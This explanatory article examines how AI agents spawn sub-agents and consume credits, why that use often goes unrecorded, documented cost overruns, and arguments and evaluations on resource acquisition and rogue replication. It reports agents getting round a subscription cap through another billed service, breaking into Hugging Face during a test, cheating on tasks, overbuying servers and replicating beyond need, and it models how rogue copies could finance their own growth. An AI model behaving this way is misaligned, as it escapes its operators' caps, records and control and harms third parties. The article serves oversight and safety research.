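# AI agents that gather resources and spawn sub-agents, and how their use of credits can be tracked

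## Agents, sub-agents, credits and how use goes unrecorded

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which lets it work through a task in many steps instead of answering once. It may use one of those tools to start sub-agents, which take over parts of the task. This work uses tokens (the fragments of text by which providers price the use of a model), rented computing time, calls to paid services and sometimes money itself. Whoever runs the agents needs a record of that spending to check the bills. The record also helps with oversight, because a running agent can hardly avoid leaving a trace of its spending somewhere. Where the record has gaps, agents become hard to count, to connect with a responsible person and to stop.

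*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Australia's Gradient Institute, breaks the agent loop into three repeating steps. The model plans how to make progress, acts through the tools it has, and observes the outcome. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns that text into actions, such as running a command or sending a message, and feeds the results back to the model. This makes the harness the natural place to count agents and record what they use, but its records can be incomplete, because an agent with permission to run any command on a computer can start a program or another agent without the harness recording it.

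### How one agent starts another

Suppose a purchasing manager asks an agent to compare forty suppliers. At some turn of the loop, the model outputs a request to start a second agent for the first ten. The harness starts a new instance of the model with a fresh context (the text the model receives as input) containing the instructions. When the new agent finishes, the harness returns its answer to the first agent as an observation. The new agent is a sub-agent, and the agent that started it is its parent. A sub-agent has its own loop and tools, and it can start sub-agents of its own unless the harness withholds the tool for doing so. The first agent and all the sub-agents below it form a delegation tree.

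A parent agent passes instructions, permissions, credentials and credits to its sub-agents. The instructions are often written in ordinary prose, which Reid and colleagues list as a risk factor because neither agent can be sure what the other knows or needs. Permissions determine what the sub-agent may do, such as which files it may read and whether it may send mail or start other agents. Credentials are the keys, passwords and signed permits that outside services use to recognise a caller. Something has to enforce a permission, whereas anyone who has a key or password, or a copy of it, can use it.

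Credits are units of permission to use a paid or limited resource, and they need not be money. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) gives as examples a procurement agent that can spend at most $500, an incident agent that can make at most 20 changes to live systems, and a research coordinator with 100 paid calls to outside services. *Bounded Agents* (2026) combines six limits in a single budget, including limits on compute cost, the number of irreversible effects and the depth of delegation.

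A careful harness checks requests against a ledger of credits granted, lent, spent and returned. *L3M* (2026) describes a design in which a parent requests a grant for the agent it wants to start. The harness admits the request only if it lies within the parent's own grant, as recorded in the ledger, and refuses a larger request outright rather than trimming it. The right to start agents is itself a permission with three settings: none, only sub-agents that end when the call that started them returns, or sub-agents that may persist. The parent lends credits to the sub-agent. The harness refuses a loan larger than what the parent has left, and the loan returns to the parent's account when the sub-agent retires.

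Other designs track spending less closely. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for agent identity, writes a budget into a signed permit as a ceiling rather than a balance. If agent A gives agent B a budget of 50 cents, the software that verifies the permit checks that the budget is not negative, but does not add up what B has spent so far. The protocol records actual costs at completion for later audit, but leaves the enforcement of totals to the system in which the agents run. Unless that system keeps a tally, an agent with a 50-cent ceiling could give five sub-agents ceilings of 50 cents each, and the five could spend $2.50 between them. This would break the rule of budget conservation, which requires that an agent's own spending plus the budgets it hands down not exceed the budget it received.

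Every tree of agents should have a principal at the top, the person or organisation on whose authority the agents act. The principal is often also the operator, who runs the agents, but when a bank runs an agent that moves a customer's money, the bank is the operator and the customer is the principal. *Bounded Agents* uses "principal" more loosely, for the human and for each agent further down the chain. The narrower sense is more useful for accountability, since an agent cannot pay a fine. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, keeps the human at the root. A sub-agent is created only when the human signs its certificate and its policy, and the software can list any agent's chain of parents up to that human.

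### How fast the tree grows

If an agent starts five others, each of those starts five, and each of those starts five more, there are 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents in total. A person started only the first, and about four fifths are on the lowest level, with three other agents between each of them and that person. At $2 of tokens per agent, the job costs $312.

With *b* sub-agents per agent and *d* levels below the first agent, the total number of agents is (*b*^(*d*+1) − 1)/(*b* − 1), and depth matters more than breadth. With three levels below the first agent, increasing the sub-agents per agent from five to six would raise the total from 156 to 259, while adding another level of five would raise it to 781. *AESP* sets a default maximum depth of five, which an operator can change. With five sub-agents per agent, that allows 781 agents if levels are counted from the human, or 3,906 if they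 are counted from the first agent. The human would have to sign for each agent, which is probably the tighter limit in practice.

Having more agents also raises the risk of harm, because each agent with authority to act could cause a failure that nobody can undo (*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, 2026). If each of the 156 agents independently had a 1 per cent chance of such a failure, the chance of at least one in the tree would be about 79 per cent. The assumption of independence is not very realistic, however. As Reid and colleagues note, a flaw in one specification recurs in every instance that runs from it, so failures may well come in clusters.

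In practice, delegation also doesn't always form a tree, because two branches may feed their results into the same later step. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* treats these joins as a bookkeeping problem, since budget ownership has to stay separate for each branch even where their work is combined.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) points out that operating-system processes have long been able to start child processes, and that in the actor model of the 1970s each unit of computation may create new ones. Agents differ, Foster writes, in that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". A programmer can often work out from the code how many children an ordinary program will start, but the number of sub-agents an agent starts can depend on how the model divides up the task at the time. Foster lists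 runaway resource consumption among the recurring failures of agents and attributes it to the older abstractions, which limit resources from outside and cannot relate what a computation uses to what its goal is worth. Developers are building more of these systems, and *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* lists several, such as AgentSpawn and AOrchestra, that construct agents for particular tasks while the work is under way.

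### Three ways in which use goes unrecorded

Unaccounted use is any use of a resource that no record links to both a known agent and a responsible person or organisation. It takes three forms, all of which can occur even when no agent misbehaves and no employee means harm.

Sometimes nobody meters the resource. For example, an engineering team might download an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can run, onto an office workstation the firm already owns, and let its agents send routine jobs there. No provider sends a bill, and nobody has switched on logging. Forty sub-agents could use the model every night, and the only trace might be a slightly higher electricity bill. A protocol like *AIP* can leave a milder version of this gap if an operator adopts the ceilings but never builds the tally that is supposed to go with them.

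In other cases, use is metered but charged to a shared or wrong identity. For example, six developers might put the same access key for a commercial model into their coding agents, which pass it on to their sub-agents. The provider's monthly invoice gives the exact total but lists only one customer. If the total doubles, nobody can tell from the invoice whose agents were responsible or how many there were. Similarly, when an agent works through an employee's own login, the log records the agent's activity as the employee's.

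An agent or a person can also obtain services outside the operator's records. For example, an agent with access to a company mailbox might need a database for a test and sign up for a hosting firm's free trial using the company's address. The hosting firm has a record of this, but the operator doesn't and may learn of the account only when the trial ends and a bill arrives. An employee who pays for an agent's subscription with a personal card creates the same gap in the operator's records.

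To track use, the office workstation needs a meter and the six developers need separate keys. The operator can find the free-trial account only through reconciliation, which means comparing two independent records, such as the provider's bill and the operator's ledger. To do this, the operator must first know which provider to ask.

### What an overseer needs to know

A manager, security team or regulator overseeing a fleet of agents must know how many are running, who answers for each, what each can still spend, and whether an order to stop would reach them all. If the lowest level of the earlier tree of 156 agents runs on the unmetered workstation, the ledger lists 31 agents and misses 125. If the 31 share one key, the overseer cannot tell which developer answers for which agent. If their budgets set ceilings but spending isn't tallied, the overseer can only guess what they can still spend.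 And if the overseer cancels the shared key, the 31 lose access to the commercial model, but the 125 may become orphaned sub-agents, which keep running after their parents have stopped. *L3M* addresses orphaned sub-agents with a rule that retiring an agent retires everything below it, but such a rule can only reach agents that the harness started and recorded.

Reid and colleagues describe the same difficulty from a governance perspective. Attribution means assigning an outcome to the agents and principals that caused it, which is simple record-keeping when there is one agent. When there are many, the context of a task is scattered across them, so no single record holds all of it and investigators may have to reconstruct the chain afterwards. Authorisation becomes less reliable because agents tend to treat requests from further up the chain as approved, so a sub-agent nobody approved can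 pass for an approved one. Oversight also becomes harder because the actions and messages that people would have to read grow with the number of agents.

That volume is already large in at least one place. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published figures about its own operations, including some on how well people can oversee its agents, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the same number, and Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives "over 30,000". All three reports rely on Anthropic's own count, so their agreement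 adds little independent support.

The figure of 30,000 counts agents running at one time, so the number that started and finished during the month was presumably much higher. The press accounts do not separate agents that people started from agents that other agents started, which is the most relevant distinction here. If each request from a person produced a tree of 156 agents, about 190 requests would account for all 30,000. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring software analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. That is roughly a thousand decisions a day for each of 30,000 agents, far more in total than any staff could read one by one.

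An AI laboratory is not a typical operator. When Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026, they found that organisations had many agents but rarely connected them deliberately, and that customer-facing systems often had only one agent active at a time. The main exception was programming, where commercial coding tools already start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Reid and colleagues consulted only a selection of firms, and they describe the market as moving fast. Still, delegation trees seem to be routine in software work and, for now, fairly unusual outside it.

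Some people who worry about such fleets are concerned mostly about error and waste, with agents that repeat work, get stuck in loops or start too many sub-agents and run up costs before anybody notices. Others worry that agents could gather money, computing power and access that nobody granted them, and keep running against the wishes of the people responsible for them.

There are four kinds of proposed remedy. Budgets that pass down from parent to sub-agent limit the total that an agent and all its descendants can spend. Identity schemes give each agent a unique name and a person or organisation responsible for it. Behavioural monitoring tracks what agents do with their tools, regardless of how much they spend. Checks by cloud providers, payment services and governments use records that the operator does not keep and its agents cannot easily alter.

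## The view that the main danger is error and waste

Much of the overspending users have reported comes from loops, retries and sub-agents with no shared limit, all of which can occur without an agent scheming or hiding anything. People who hold this view conclude that operators should deal with these faults first, because they are already costing money.

A small fault can become expensive because the harness sends the model the agent's whole context at every turn, so the agent's history is billed repeatedly. If the first call takes *c* tokens and each turn adds *g* more, then *n* calls take *nc* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens of input. An agent that starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per turn uses 190,000 tokens in ten calls and 10.9 million in a hundred, so ten times as many calls cost about 57 times as much. If eight sub-agents fall into the same loop, the total is eight times larger,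 and all of this can happen during an employee's lunch break.

The view also has practical appeal. A spending cap stops a confused agent and a disloyal one at the same amount, so the operator doesn't need to work out what the agent was trying to do. Caps cost little compared with research into the motives of language models, and programmers have used similar limits on ordinary software for decades.

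### Khan's catalogue of overruns

The most systematic evidence comes from public fault reports by users and developers. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), by an independent researcher, collects 110 of them from GitHub, where developers publish code and users file complaints and requests as "issues". Khan started with agent-building projects that had at least 1,000 stars (GitHub's form of bookmark) and kept 21 that either offered a setting for budgets, costs or token limits, or had an issue whose title mentioned runaway spending. Khan then searched their issues for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and included those that reported a loss or a multiplied token count, described a specific way of failing, or drew an acknowledgement from a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project's code.

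Khan counts 63 of the 110 as confirmed overruns, in which a user described a reproducible fault that ran up costs. The other 47 are supplementary. In 28 of these, a maintainer admitted that a budget feature was missing or broken. Another 14 are requests for such a feature with no associated overrun, and 5 are borderline.

To check the coding, a second person who had not seen the original labels sorted the same issues into fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' comments and feature requests. The two coders agreed on 101 of 113 ratings, a total that includes three ratings left over from an earlier numbering of the entries. Two people sorting at random would also agree sometimes, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

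κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder used each label. The observed agreement was 0.894, and kappa was 0.837, which is strong by the usual conventions and implies a chance agreement of about 0.35. The coders had the most trouble with issues phrased as questions. For example, a question about whether users can control some setting could be a feature request or a complaint about an unfixed bug.

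However, those four labels do not match the split between 63 and 47, since 82 of the 110 entries are labelled as bugs. Khan counted 63 confirmed overruns by grouping the entries again, an editorial step that the kappa of 0.837 does not cover. Another researcher working from the same issues might well count a different number as confirmed.

Khan also sorted all 110 entries by what drove up the cost, and arrived at eight types.

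| Type | Entries | Projects | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry loop | 27 | 12 | The agent repeats a failing step | A LangGraph agent that kept calling the model after an error |
| Cost observability | 22 | 9 | The software reports usage wrongly or not at all | Pydantic AI issues in which the usage figure was missing or wrong |
| Context amplification | 13 | 7 | The text sent to the model keeps growing | A Mastra component that sent up to 2 million tokens in one call while observing another agent's work |
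| Storage amplification | 13 | 5 | Costs grow with stored data, to judge by the name | No individual case described |
| Missing budget | 12 | 6 | The framework has no working cap on total spending | A Pydantic AI documentation example that failed on its own default token limit |
| Delegation fan-out | 11 | 6 | Several sub-agents draw on one budget at once | No individual case described, though in Khan's reconstruction three sub-agents spent 69 units against a cap of 60 |
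| Dropped provider options | 6 | 3 | A setting chosen by the user never takes effect | A user who wanted no retries after a timeout, and whose retry limit the software ignored |
| Multimodal amplification | 6 | 2 | An image enters the prompt as an enormous string of text | One image that became 254,201 tokens, about 31 times what the model could accept |

Khan does not state the type of every case, so the Pydantic AI examples are matched to their types by description.

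Delegation fan-out is the type most specific to trees of agents, and it can push spending past a cap that looks sound. Suppose a parent has $1 left and eight sub-agents are each about to make a 60-cent call. Each sub-agent's code checks the balance, finds enough money, makes the call and then records the cost. If all eight check before any of them records a cost, they spend $4.80. The same code works with one agent, so a developer could test it for months without seeing the fault.

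Khan's eight types are less reliable than the main labels. When a second rater sorted the 110 entries by mechanism, kappa was only 0.44, which is usually read as moderate agreement. Two types did better, cost observability at 0.78 and multimodal amplification at 0.65. (Khan's limitations section reports the 0.44 but says a few lines later that a single coder assigned the mechanisms, presumably a leftover from an earlier draft.) Disagreement is understandable because one incident can have several causes. The user whose retry limit was ignored suffered both a retry loop and a dropped option, and Khan treats the LangGraph case as a model retry loop in one place and as an example of a missing budget in another. The table therefore suggests that quite different faults lead to the same kind of bill, but it is not reliable enough to show that retry loops are twice as common as missing budgets, even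 within this collection.

The reported losses are mostly modest. The largest, about $2,150 of unintended spending by one user, makes up most of the catalogue's total. Another user lost $235 in four days to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Maintainers often fixed the fault within a day or two of a report. Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it, but such cases would often go unreported, since a user whose cap stopped a loop after 30 cents has little reason to file an issue.

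### Why the catalogue cannot show how common overruns are

Khan says the catalogue shows that overruns recur across independent projects but doesn't show how often they happen. The search began with projects that mostly had some visible connection to budgets, looked for issues containing words about budget trouble, and kept those that described it. A collection built this way would contain overruns even if they were rare.

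Estimating how often overruns happen requires a denominator, such as the number of agent runs over the same period, and Khan had no access to one. The 63 confirmed overruns would be about one in 160,000 sessions if the 21 projects' users ran ten million, and about one in 1,600 if they ran a hundred thousand. The count of overruns is also doubtful, because it leaves out closed products such as Cursor and Replit Agent and projects in languages other than English, and because many firms presumably pay for overruns without reporting them on GitHub.

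Khan tried to reduce the selection problem with a second sample of 20 projects, chosen by popularity with no filter for cost-related words. Of the 3,461 issues collected from these projects, Khan examined 186 and found 63 that seemed to qualify, spread over 12 projects. The first sample's total was also 63, by coincidence. This is decent evidence that the first 21 projects were not unusual. But only one person coded the second sample, and for most of the 63 issues the evidence was only the title and first comment. The sample also does not show how many of the projects' users had these problems.

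The catalogue has 18 entries from 2023, 25 from 2024, 52 from 2025 and 15 from the first months of 2026. Khan does not interpret this as a worsening trend, because the number of agent projects and users grew over the same years.

The catalogue has a more serious limitation as evidence that error is the *main* danger. That claim compares accidents with deliberate misuse, and Khan searched only for accidents. People use issue trackers to report software faults. An employee who runs private jobs on the company's key will not file an issue about it, and an operator can't report spending that an agent has successfully concealed. Also, 95 of the 110 entries date from before 2026, so they mostly concern agents less capable than current ones. The catalogue therefore shows that serious overspending can happen without scheming, but not that scheming is rare or will stay rare.

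### How three overruns happened

The best-documented accident of 2026 involved DN42, a network that hobbyists run for practice, mostly on small rented servers. Lan Tian published a first-hand account in May, *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026), and InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes how the bill grew. Someone gave an agent full access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and a deadline for scanning the network, which means probing its addresses to see which ones answer. The agent decided it needed to scan at 20 gigabits per second with spare capacity. It ordered five large servers with 48 virtual processors each, and equipment to spread traffic among them.

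The agent placed the order through a template, a file describing a set of machines for AWS to create automatically. It applied the template repeatedly, which duplicated the whole set. The operator noticed a day later, when a charge of $6,531.30 appeared on their card. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. People who discussed the case estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the work.

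The agent badly overestimated the size of the job, then bought the oversized solution several times over. A limit on repeated orders would have prevented only the second mistake, but a person who had to approve the first order would probably have caught both, because 240 processors is obviously too many for scanning a hobby network. Lan Tian's account also has sections headed "Gaslighting the AI Agent" and "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic", which suggest that members of the network were toying with the agent and may have added to its costs. If so, the case was not purely an accident. According to Lan Tian's chat logs, the operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed".

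The second case has no dollar figure. A user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, described it on the company's forum in a post named after the model involved, *GPT-5.6*. The user regularly ran jobs with several sub-agents, and larger ones had finished without trouble earlier in July. On 29 July, a smaller job made about 25,000 calls, restarted 76 times and produced no results. The user watched the application slow down, go blank and restart, and at one point it prompted them to log in again. From the logs, the user concluded that the program was stuck in a cycle of restarting and compacting (replacing a long context with a summary so that work can continue).

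That is the user's own diagnosis, but others have reported similar problems. In another forum post, *Codex got stuck in a 9-hour loop*, a user reported losing a whole week's allowance and asked for a warning when one task uses an unusual amount. The $235 Claude Code loss in Khan's catalogue also came from a compaction loop, and a related entry lists at least ten more issues with the same pattern, filed between August and December 2025. Two competing products therefore seem to have had much the same fault.

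The two Codex users lost an allowance, whereas the DN42 operator lost money. A subscription with a usage limit is a crude cap. It limited how much each user could lose, but it did not stop the loops until the allowance ran out.

The third case comes from a forum discussion called *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*. One user had found that Codex, by default and without being asked, gave each new sub-agent most of its parent's conversation history. Another user then counted roughly 120 sub-agents in a single thread and thought this might explain their heavy usage. If a parent passed on 100,000 tokens of history to each of 120 sub-agents, they would take in 12 million tokens before any of them began work. Discounts for repeated text would reduce the charge, and Khan puts Anthropic's rate for such text at a tenth of the normal price.

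OpenAI's documentation page *Subagents* says that sub-agents use more tokens than a single agent doing a comparable job, and that Codex starts them only when a user explicitly asks. So the user may well have approved all 120, but had not seen how much each would carry. Every agent may have worked as designed. This case is the weakest evidence of the three, since the user suspected the cause but did not trace a particular bill to it, though it depends the most on delegation.

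### Whether the same gaps would hide deliberate diversion

These incidents also support a more worried reading. Accidental overspending should be the easiest kind to notice, because it is large and sudden and nobody is trying to hide it. If the DN42 agent's operator learned of thousands of dollars in spending only from a card charge, then a person or an agent who quietly diverted a much smaller amount would probably go unnoticed. On this argument, the recorded accidents show that detection failed, so they should not reassure anyone about what operators have missed.

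InfoQ's second case gives the objection some support. A three-person agency normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers copied access keys from one of its servers and used them to run Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to language models. In a single day they ran up $14,000 in charges, more than 900 times the usual monthly bill. The keys gave full access to Bedrock, although the agency had planned only a chatbot on a cheap model, which it expected to cost less than $100. InfoQ reports that in this case too, the problem showed up on the credit card before AWS flagged it. AWS's billing data can run up to 24 hours behind actual use, so both theft and accidental overspending can go unnoticed in the meantime.

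Defenders of the error-and-waste view can accept all of this and answer that ordinary caps deal with both problems, since a cap limits spending whether the cause is a thief or a loop. Khan, writing about caps in general, argues that a program's spending stays within its budget "whatever the trigger", provided the estimates and usage reports behind the cap are sound. Google Cloud's spend caps are similarly intended to act before "a runaway model, an infinite loop, or a massive query" can inflate the bill. According to heise online's *Google Cloud hits the brakes on AI costs*, the system warns the customer when a project reaches its limit and then automatically pauses the project's calls to the paid service. Google at first offered the feature only to selected customers.

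How well a spending cap works depends on how quickly it acts. AWS's budget tool relies on delayed billing data, so it can respond after the money has been spent. One practitioner cited by InfoQ estimated that the entire $14,000 could have been spent during that delay. Microsoft criticizes monthly caps for the same reason, since they act on a total that is known only after the run that overspent has finished. Morales, writing for Tom's Hardware, reports that a Google Cloud customer with a $7 budget woke up to an $18,000 bill after an attacker found a forgotten public key and sent 60,000 requests. A $1,400 spending cap was in place but did not stop the charges.

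A cap that checks usage as it happens works much better. *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026) describes one in Codex, where all the sub-agents draw on a shared ledger. When the budget runs out, each active thread can finish its current response and then has to stop. Ten threads with responses of about 2,000 tokens could therefore overshoot by about 20,000 tokens, which an operator can allow for in advance and which is negligible compared with the AWS and Google cases.

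Operators can also monitor purchases as they happen rather than wait for the bill. AWS records the start of a server or a call to a model within minutes, although the cost appears up to a day later. InfoQ recommends alerts on those records, along with rules that prevent an agent's account from starting large machines or using models it doesn't need, and argues that these controls would have blocked both of the incidents it describes. That seems right for the stolen keys, at least if the agency had limited them to the cheap model. It is a little optimistic for DN42, because an agent that applies its template repeatedly could run up a large bill with small machines too. The operator would still want to limit how many machines the agent may start.

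Prompt caps therefore answer a good part of the objection, but they catch runaway spending more reliably than deliberate diversion. A runaway loop will eventually hit any cap, while someone diverting credits can choose an amount that stays under it. If an agent has a daily cap of $100, needs $40 for its task and spends another $40 on something nobody authorised, it never reaches the cap. An agent can also get around a cap by finding another source of credit. In the post *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a user reports that a Codex session reached its limit and then wrote scripts that used a separately billed service.

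The cap limits the agent's cost to $100 a day, which may satisfy an operator who measures harm in money. But the bill is a poor measure of the damage if the unauthorised $40 paid for an attack on another company's servers or for a copy of the agent running somewhere else.

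## The view that agents could gather resources and escape control

People who worry about loss of control are more concerned about a hidden copy of an agent than about what the copy costs. They argue that, whatever its goal, a capable agent has reason to gather money, computing power and access, and that caps and stop orders no longer affect it once it runs on resources the operator has no record of.

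Long before language models could act as agents, researchers argued that AI agents could gather resources and escape control. The evidence is recent and comes mostly from tests. These show that agents' ability to replicate has grown quickly, but there is very little sign that they replicate without some encouragement in their instructions.

### Why resources help with almost any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a robot built only to play chess. More computing power would let the robot look further ahead, money would buy more computing power, and the robot could not win games while switched off. Omohundro concluded that, without special precautions, it would try to acquire resources, copy itself onto other machines and resist being turned off.

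The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that intelligent agents with very different final goals would share several instrumental goals (steps towards their final goals), including staying in operation and acquiring resources. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, give the example of an agent that manages a company's supply chain. The agent would have reason to secure backup suppliers in case of disruption, acquire its own computing power to respond faster, and avoid a shutdown that would interrupt its work at a busy moment. It would not need to desire power to do any of these things, because all three help the supply chain run well.

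The argument depends on the agent gaining more than it loses by gathering resources. An agent comparing forty suppliers would gain almost nothing from a second server, and it might fail at its task if the operator noticed the purchase and stopped the agent. An agent whose goal takes years, or has no natural end, would gain much more.

Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, first circulated in 2019. They modelled an agent's surroundings as a set of states, each with a reward, and actions that lead from one state to another. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward on average. Turner and colleagues then examined what optimal policies have in common across many reward functions, each representing a different goal.

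Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown or stay on and choose among three other outcomes, and it cares only about which outcome it reaches. If the rewards for the four outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is optimal for three quarters of the possible goals. With *k* other outcomes, the share is *k*/(*k* + 1), or 99 per cent when *k* is 99. Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with suitable symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open. Money and computing power matter because they give an agent more options.

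The proof doesn't settle how a trained model behaves, because it concerns optimal policies across a whole range of goals. Developers train models to follow instructions rather than picking goals at random, and a reward that penalises unauthorised purchases can make staying within a budget optimal. Training also doesn't find optimal policies, and a model trained with rewards need not pursue reward afterwards. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to many decision-makers that fall short of optimal. But that result also concerns how many settings of a system would lead it to seek power, and only experiments can show which setting a particular training process will produce.

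One simple experiment shows that training can produce this kind of behaviour. Grey and Segerie describe agents that learned to play hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to seize movable blocks and lock them in place as barriers, although the agents earned points only for hiding or finding each other. However, the hiders could take the blocks freely without breaking any rule, whereas the servers and accounts that a working agent might want belong to somebody, and the agent's instructions may forbid it to use them.

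### Resources for a task and resources as an end

The DN42 agent bought oversized servers for its scan in order to finish a task. An agent that seeks resources as an end would keep gathering them after finishing its task, or would gather them whatever the task was. Omohundro and Bostrom describe an intermediate case, in which agents seek resources only as a means, but to a goal so open-ended that more resources would always help.

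Current training gives agents an obvious reason to take resources for a task. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that developers reward models for solving problems by whatever means they can find, or at least for convincing people that they have solved them. The evaluation group METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. An agent with such habits might well take an unused server if doing so helped it finish. Taking a server for one task is quite different from wanting servers in general, but training that often rewards extra resources could conceivably produce a habit of gathering them even where they serve no purpose.

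Whether an agent gathers resources for a specific task or for an open-ended goal matters little to a victim. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, they seem to have wanted to learn how the test was scored, but the company still had to deal with a break-in. The difference matters more to the operator, because an agent that takes resources for a task should stop when the task ends or when the operator supplies what it needs. An agent with an open-ended goal has reason to keep gathering resources and to hide what it has gathered.

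An operator can check whether an agent releases resources once its job is done. If an agent rents a server on Monday, finishes the job on Tuesday and releases the server that evening, it probably rented it for the job. If the server is still running on Friday, the charge alone doesn't show whether the agent left it running by mistake, a sub-agent was orphaned, or something is using the server for another purpose.

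### How rogue replication would work

Rogue replication is when an AI system copies itself, obtains computing power and keeps running without authorisation. METR described the threat in 2024 in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. Air, Volkov and colleagues write in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) that METR treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat.

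The process has four steps, and failure at any one stops it. The system must first get computing power, which it can rent or steal. It then has to run a copy of itself on that hardware, which requires the model's weights (the files of numbers that make up the model), a harness and a machine with enough memory. It must also earn or take enough to cover its costs, and keep running despite software faults, closed accounts and attempts to remove it.

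Different models would face different obstacles. The weights of a commercial model such as Claude stay on the company's servers, so a rogue copy would first need to steal them or use another model. Open-weight models avoid that problem, but they have generally been less capable so far, which would probably make it harder for them to earn enough to cover their running costs.

Anthropic and OpenAI came to give autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies while models' measured ability to replicate was rising. As Air and colleagues recount, Anthropic's policy originally listed it as a trigger for stricter safeguards. The company reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved replication from the abilities it tracks to a research category, so a model's ability to replicate no longer determines whether the company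 can release it.

The economics of the chain depend on a few numbers. Suppose each copy earns *r* dollars a day and costs *c* to run, and a new copy costs *s* to start. If all the surplus goes into new copies, the population grows each day by the fraction

*g* = (*r* − *c*) / *s*

If each copy of an agent earns $30 a day, costs $24 to run and costs $60 to start, it has $6 left over each day. Ten copies can therefore pay for an eleventh on the first day. The population grows by 10 per cent a day and doubles in about a week, so ten copies become about 174 after 30 days and about 3,000 after 60.

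If each copy earns only $20 a day, it loses $4 a day. Ten copies with $1,000 saved between them would run out of money after 25 days, or somewhat later if they shut some copies down to save rent. A fall in each copy's daily earnings from $30 to $24 is therefore enough to stop the rapid growth, and if earnings fell to $20, all the copies would eventually shut down.

If a fraction *d* of the copies shut down each day, because providers close them or they break down beyond repair, growth falls to roughly *g* − *d*. In this example, closing one copy in twenty each day would halve the growth, and closing one in ten would keep the population constant. Defenders could therefore contain the population without finding every copy, though they would need to find them all to end it.

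The $24 running cost is at the low end of the range that Air and colleagues report. They estimate that renting an A100, a processor that can run a fairly small but capable open-weight model, costs $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. At $48, a copy that earns $30 a day would lose $18 a day. A larger model in their tests needed two newer processors, which together cost $5 to $8 an hour, or $120 to $192 a day.

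If a copy steals computing time on someone else's server instead of paying rent, even $20 of earnings would allow growth of a third per day at the same starting cost. The server's owner may notice, which raises *d*. Still, a replicating agent that can break into servers has less need for a profitable business.

### What the evaluations found

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested whether agents make more copies of themselves than a job requires when no one has told them to replicate. Each agent ran as a service on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of machines and can start more copies of them. The researchers gave each of 21 models ten trials in each of two settings. The 21 include some models twice, because the researchers ran them with and without extended reasoning.

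In one setting, the agent's service became overloaded and the agent had to restore it. In the other, an automatic process kept removing instances of the service to save resources, and the agent had to keep the service available. Zhang and colleagues defined the overuse rate as the share of trials in which an agent created more copies than the task required.

| Model | Overuse when overloaded | Overuse when instances were being removed |
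|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen-2.5-72b both replicated successfully in every trial of the overload setting, but only Qwen made too many copies. A model's ability to replicate is therefore a poor guide to whether it will show restraint. With only ten trials, a result of 90 per cent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 60 to 98 per cent. Even so, chance can't plausibly explain Claude Sonnet 4's change from none in ten to nine in ten.

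Zhang and colleagues report that over half of the agents showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication under pressure. In the setting where instances were disappearing, 11 of the 21 entries overused resources in at least three of their ten trials. If each model counts only once, the figure is 9 of 18, exactly half.

The pressure came largely from the assignment. The researchers told the agent that its "primary mission" was to keep the service continuously available and that it had to respond if instances began to disappear. They counted the task as complete only if the agent created a separate deployment beyond the reach of the process removing its instances. A cautious human engineer might also start a few spare instances under those instructions. The results are good evidence that agents can take more resources than a task needs, but not that these agents wanted to survive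 for its own sake.

A score of zero on the overuse measure also may not mean that an agent showed restraint in the trials where instances were disappearing. Qwen-2.5-72b replicated in eight of those ten trials, yet the researchers report its total number of copies as zero. By the paper's definition the total should be at least eight, so they presumably counted something narrower in that setting.

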